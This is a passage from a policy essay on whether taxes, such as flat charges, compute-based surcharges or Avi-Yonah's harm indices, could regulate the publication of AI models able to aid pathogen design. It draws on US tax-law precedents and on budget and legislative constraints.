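A flat charge would avoid this problem. If the charge were $100,000 for every unapproved pathogen model, the small laboratory would save money by hosting its model for the first three years. But the amount would no longer depend on compute, and the tax would become a fine for publishing without approved safeguards. Unlike the insurance payment, which never exceeded the price of insurance, this charge works only if it exceeds the cost of the safeguards. A charge high enough to give laboratories a reason to seek the waiver would therefore look more like a penalty.

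A tax that works as a penalty wouldn't necessarily be unlawful. The Supreme Court under Chief Justice Taft struck down the child labour tax because, in its view, Congress had no other power to control child labour. Modern judges read the commerce power far more broadly, and Congress could use it to openly penalise the unsafe publication of AI models. Calling the charge a tax would still affect how people could challenge it, because US law generally prevents them from suing to block a tax before they pay it. That is why Drexel, the furniture company that challenged the child labour tax, paid first and sued for a refund. A university that officials had wrongly classified as liable might be unable to pay a large tax in order to challenge it.

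Like the match tax, the $100 million charge works as a ban for nearly every laboratory, since a tax schedule can copy any limit. The ban is crude because a vaccine model and a model for making a virus more contagious face the same charge. White phosphorus matches had a safe substitute, but a vaccine designer who needs data on dangerous viruses may have none. Lawmakers could exempt vaccine work, but the tax would then need an approval office to decide which projects qualified.

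So a domain-differentiated tax can be more than category regulation. The ozone tax, for example, had categories and was a real tax. But the versions likely to affect small pathogen laboratories would be just category regulation, because within the category they could be based only on compute, and a charge tied to compute is too small to matter.

### Avi-Yonah's harm index

In the published lecture *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025), a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the case for a tax that varies with performance instead of category. He argues that steering behaviour is a normal job for the tax system. He estimates that the rules that raise and redistribute revenue would fill about 150 of the Internal Revenue Code's 5,000 pages, and that most of the rest encourage or discourage something. He also thinks taxes often steer behaviour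 better than bans, and cites the failure of Prohibition and the taxes on alcohol that followed it.

He doubts the European Union's approach of sorting AI uses into risk classes, because AI keeps changing and a legislature can't expect its classification to stay right. He finds lawsuits too slow, noting that the copyright case over Google's scanning of library books took ten years. He proposes instead a set of indices that score each AI program on particular harms, such as how much copyrighted material its developer used or how often it makes things up. An income tax on the program would depend on its scores, and officials could update the indices as the technology changed.

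This answers part of the objection about categories. A developer who cut false answers by a fifth would get a better score and a lower tax without having to move to another legal class, much as companies paid less ozone tax for each pound of chemical they avoided. The index suits harms that are frequent and easy to count, but for a rare catastrophe the score would have to come from expert judgement. Avi-Yonah compares his indices to companies' environmental and social ratings, which investors use widely, but agencies often rate the same company quite differently.

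Other parts of his design fit small biological laboratories badly. An income tax collects nothing from a university that gives its model away. He would have countries tax programs based on where their users are, but a developer can't see who is using a downloaded file. He would also encourage companies to put each AI program in its own corporate shell by making parent companies fully liable if they didn't. A shell with few assets can't pay large damages, so this could weaken the incentive that liability gives a large developer.

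Avi-Yonah says his proposal is for current AI, not future systems more capable than people, and he accepts that other rules may be needed alongside it. His best evidence comes from harms that differ a good deal from a pandemic. He also observes that an ideal regulatory tax raises no money, because it ends the behaviour it targets. This makes economic sense but is awkward in US law, where a charge must raise some revenue to count as a tax.

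### What the tax form adds and what it loses

Raising revenue is the weakest reason to tax pathogen models. A surcharge that developers would pay raises very little money, and a small tax on frontier training could fund the inspectors instead.

Faivre and Cen's point about using an established tax collector is stronger, but responsibility for a tax can move to another agency. The firearms tax began under the Treasury, but in 2002 Congress moved ATF to the Justice Department, presumably because ATF's main job was no longer collecting money. A surcharge on pathogen data would need biologists from the start, so the established collector would do little more than collect the money.

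Budget reconciliation makes it easier to pass a tax in the US Senate, but it limits what else can go in the bill. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Florida AG Slashes Red Tape On Rifles, Shotguns* reports that in 2025 the Senate parliamentarian struck out language removing silencers and similar weapons from the National Firearms Act but left the tax cut in. An AI surcharge could probably pass this way, but rules on inspecting laboratories might not.

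A later majority could repeal the surcharge as easily as an earlier one passed it. Representative Jason Smith, who takes credit for the 2025 bill, says in *Working Families Tax Cuts Delivers a Massive Win for the Second Amendment* (2026) that the ruling against the paperwork followed from removing the tax. His side ended the registration rules without the votes to repeal them directly. In the European Union, taxes are generally harder to pass than regulation such as the AI Act, because tax laws generally need the agreement of every member government, while the AI Act needed only a qualified majority.

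Despite these advantages, a tax by itself gives officials no power to inspect a laboratory or refuse permission. Hendrix repeats the Supreme Court's statement in the insurance case that the taxing power extends to making people pay money into the Treasury, "no more". Officials could check and refuse buyers under the firearms law because Congress had attached approval rules to the tax. Without such rules, a tax office that received $100 million from a group it suspected of planning an attack would have no grounds to refuse the payment. It could report the group to the police, but they would need another law to stop the group from training its model.
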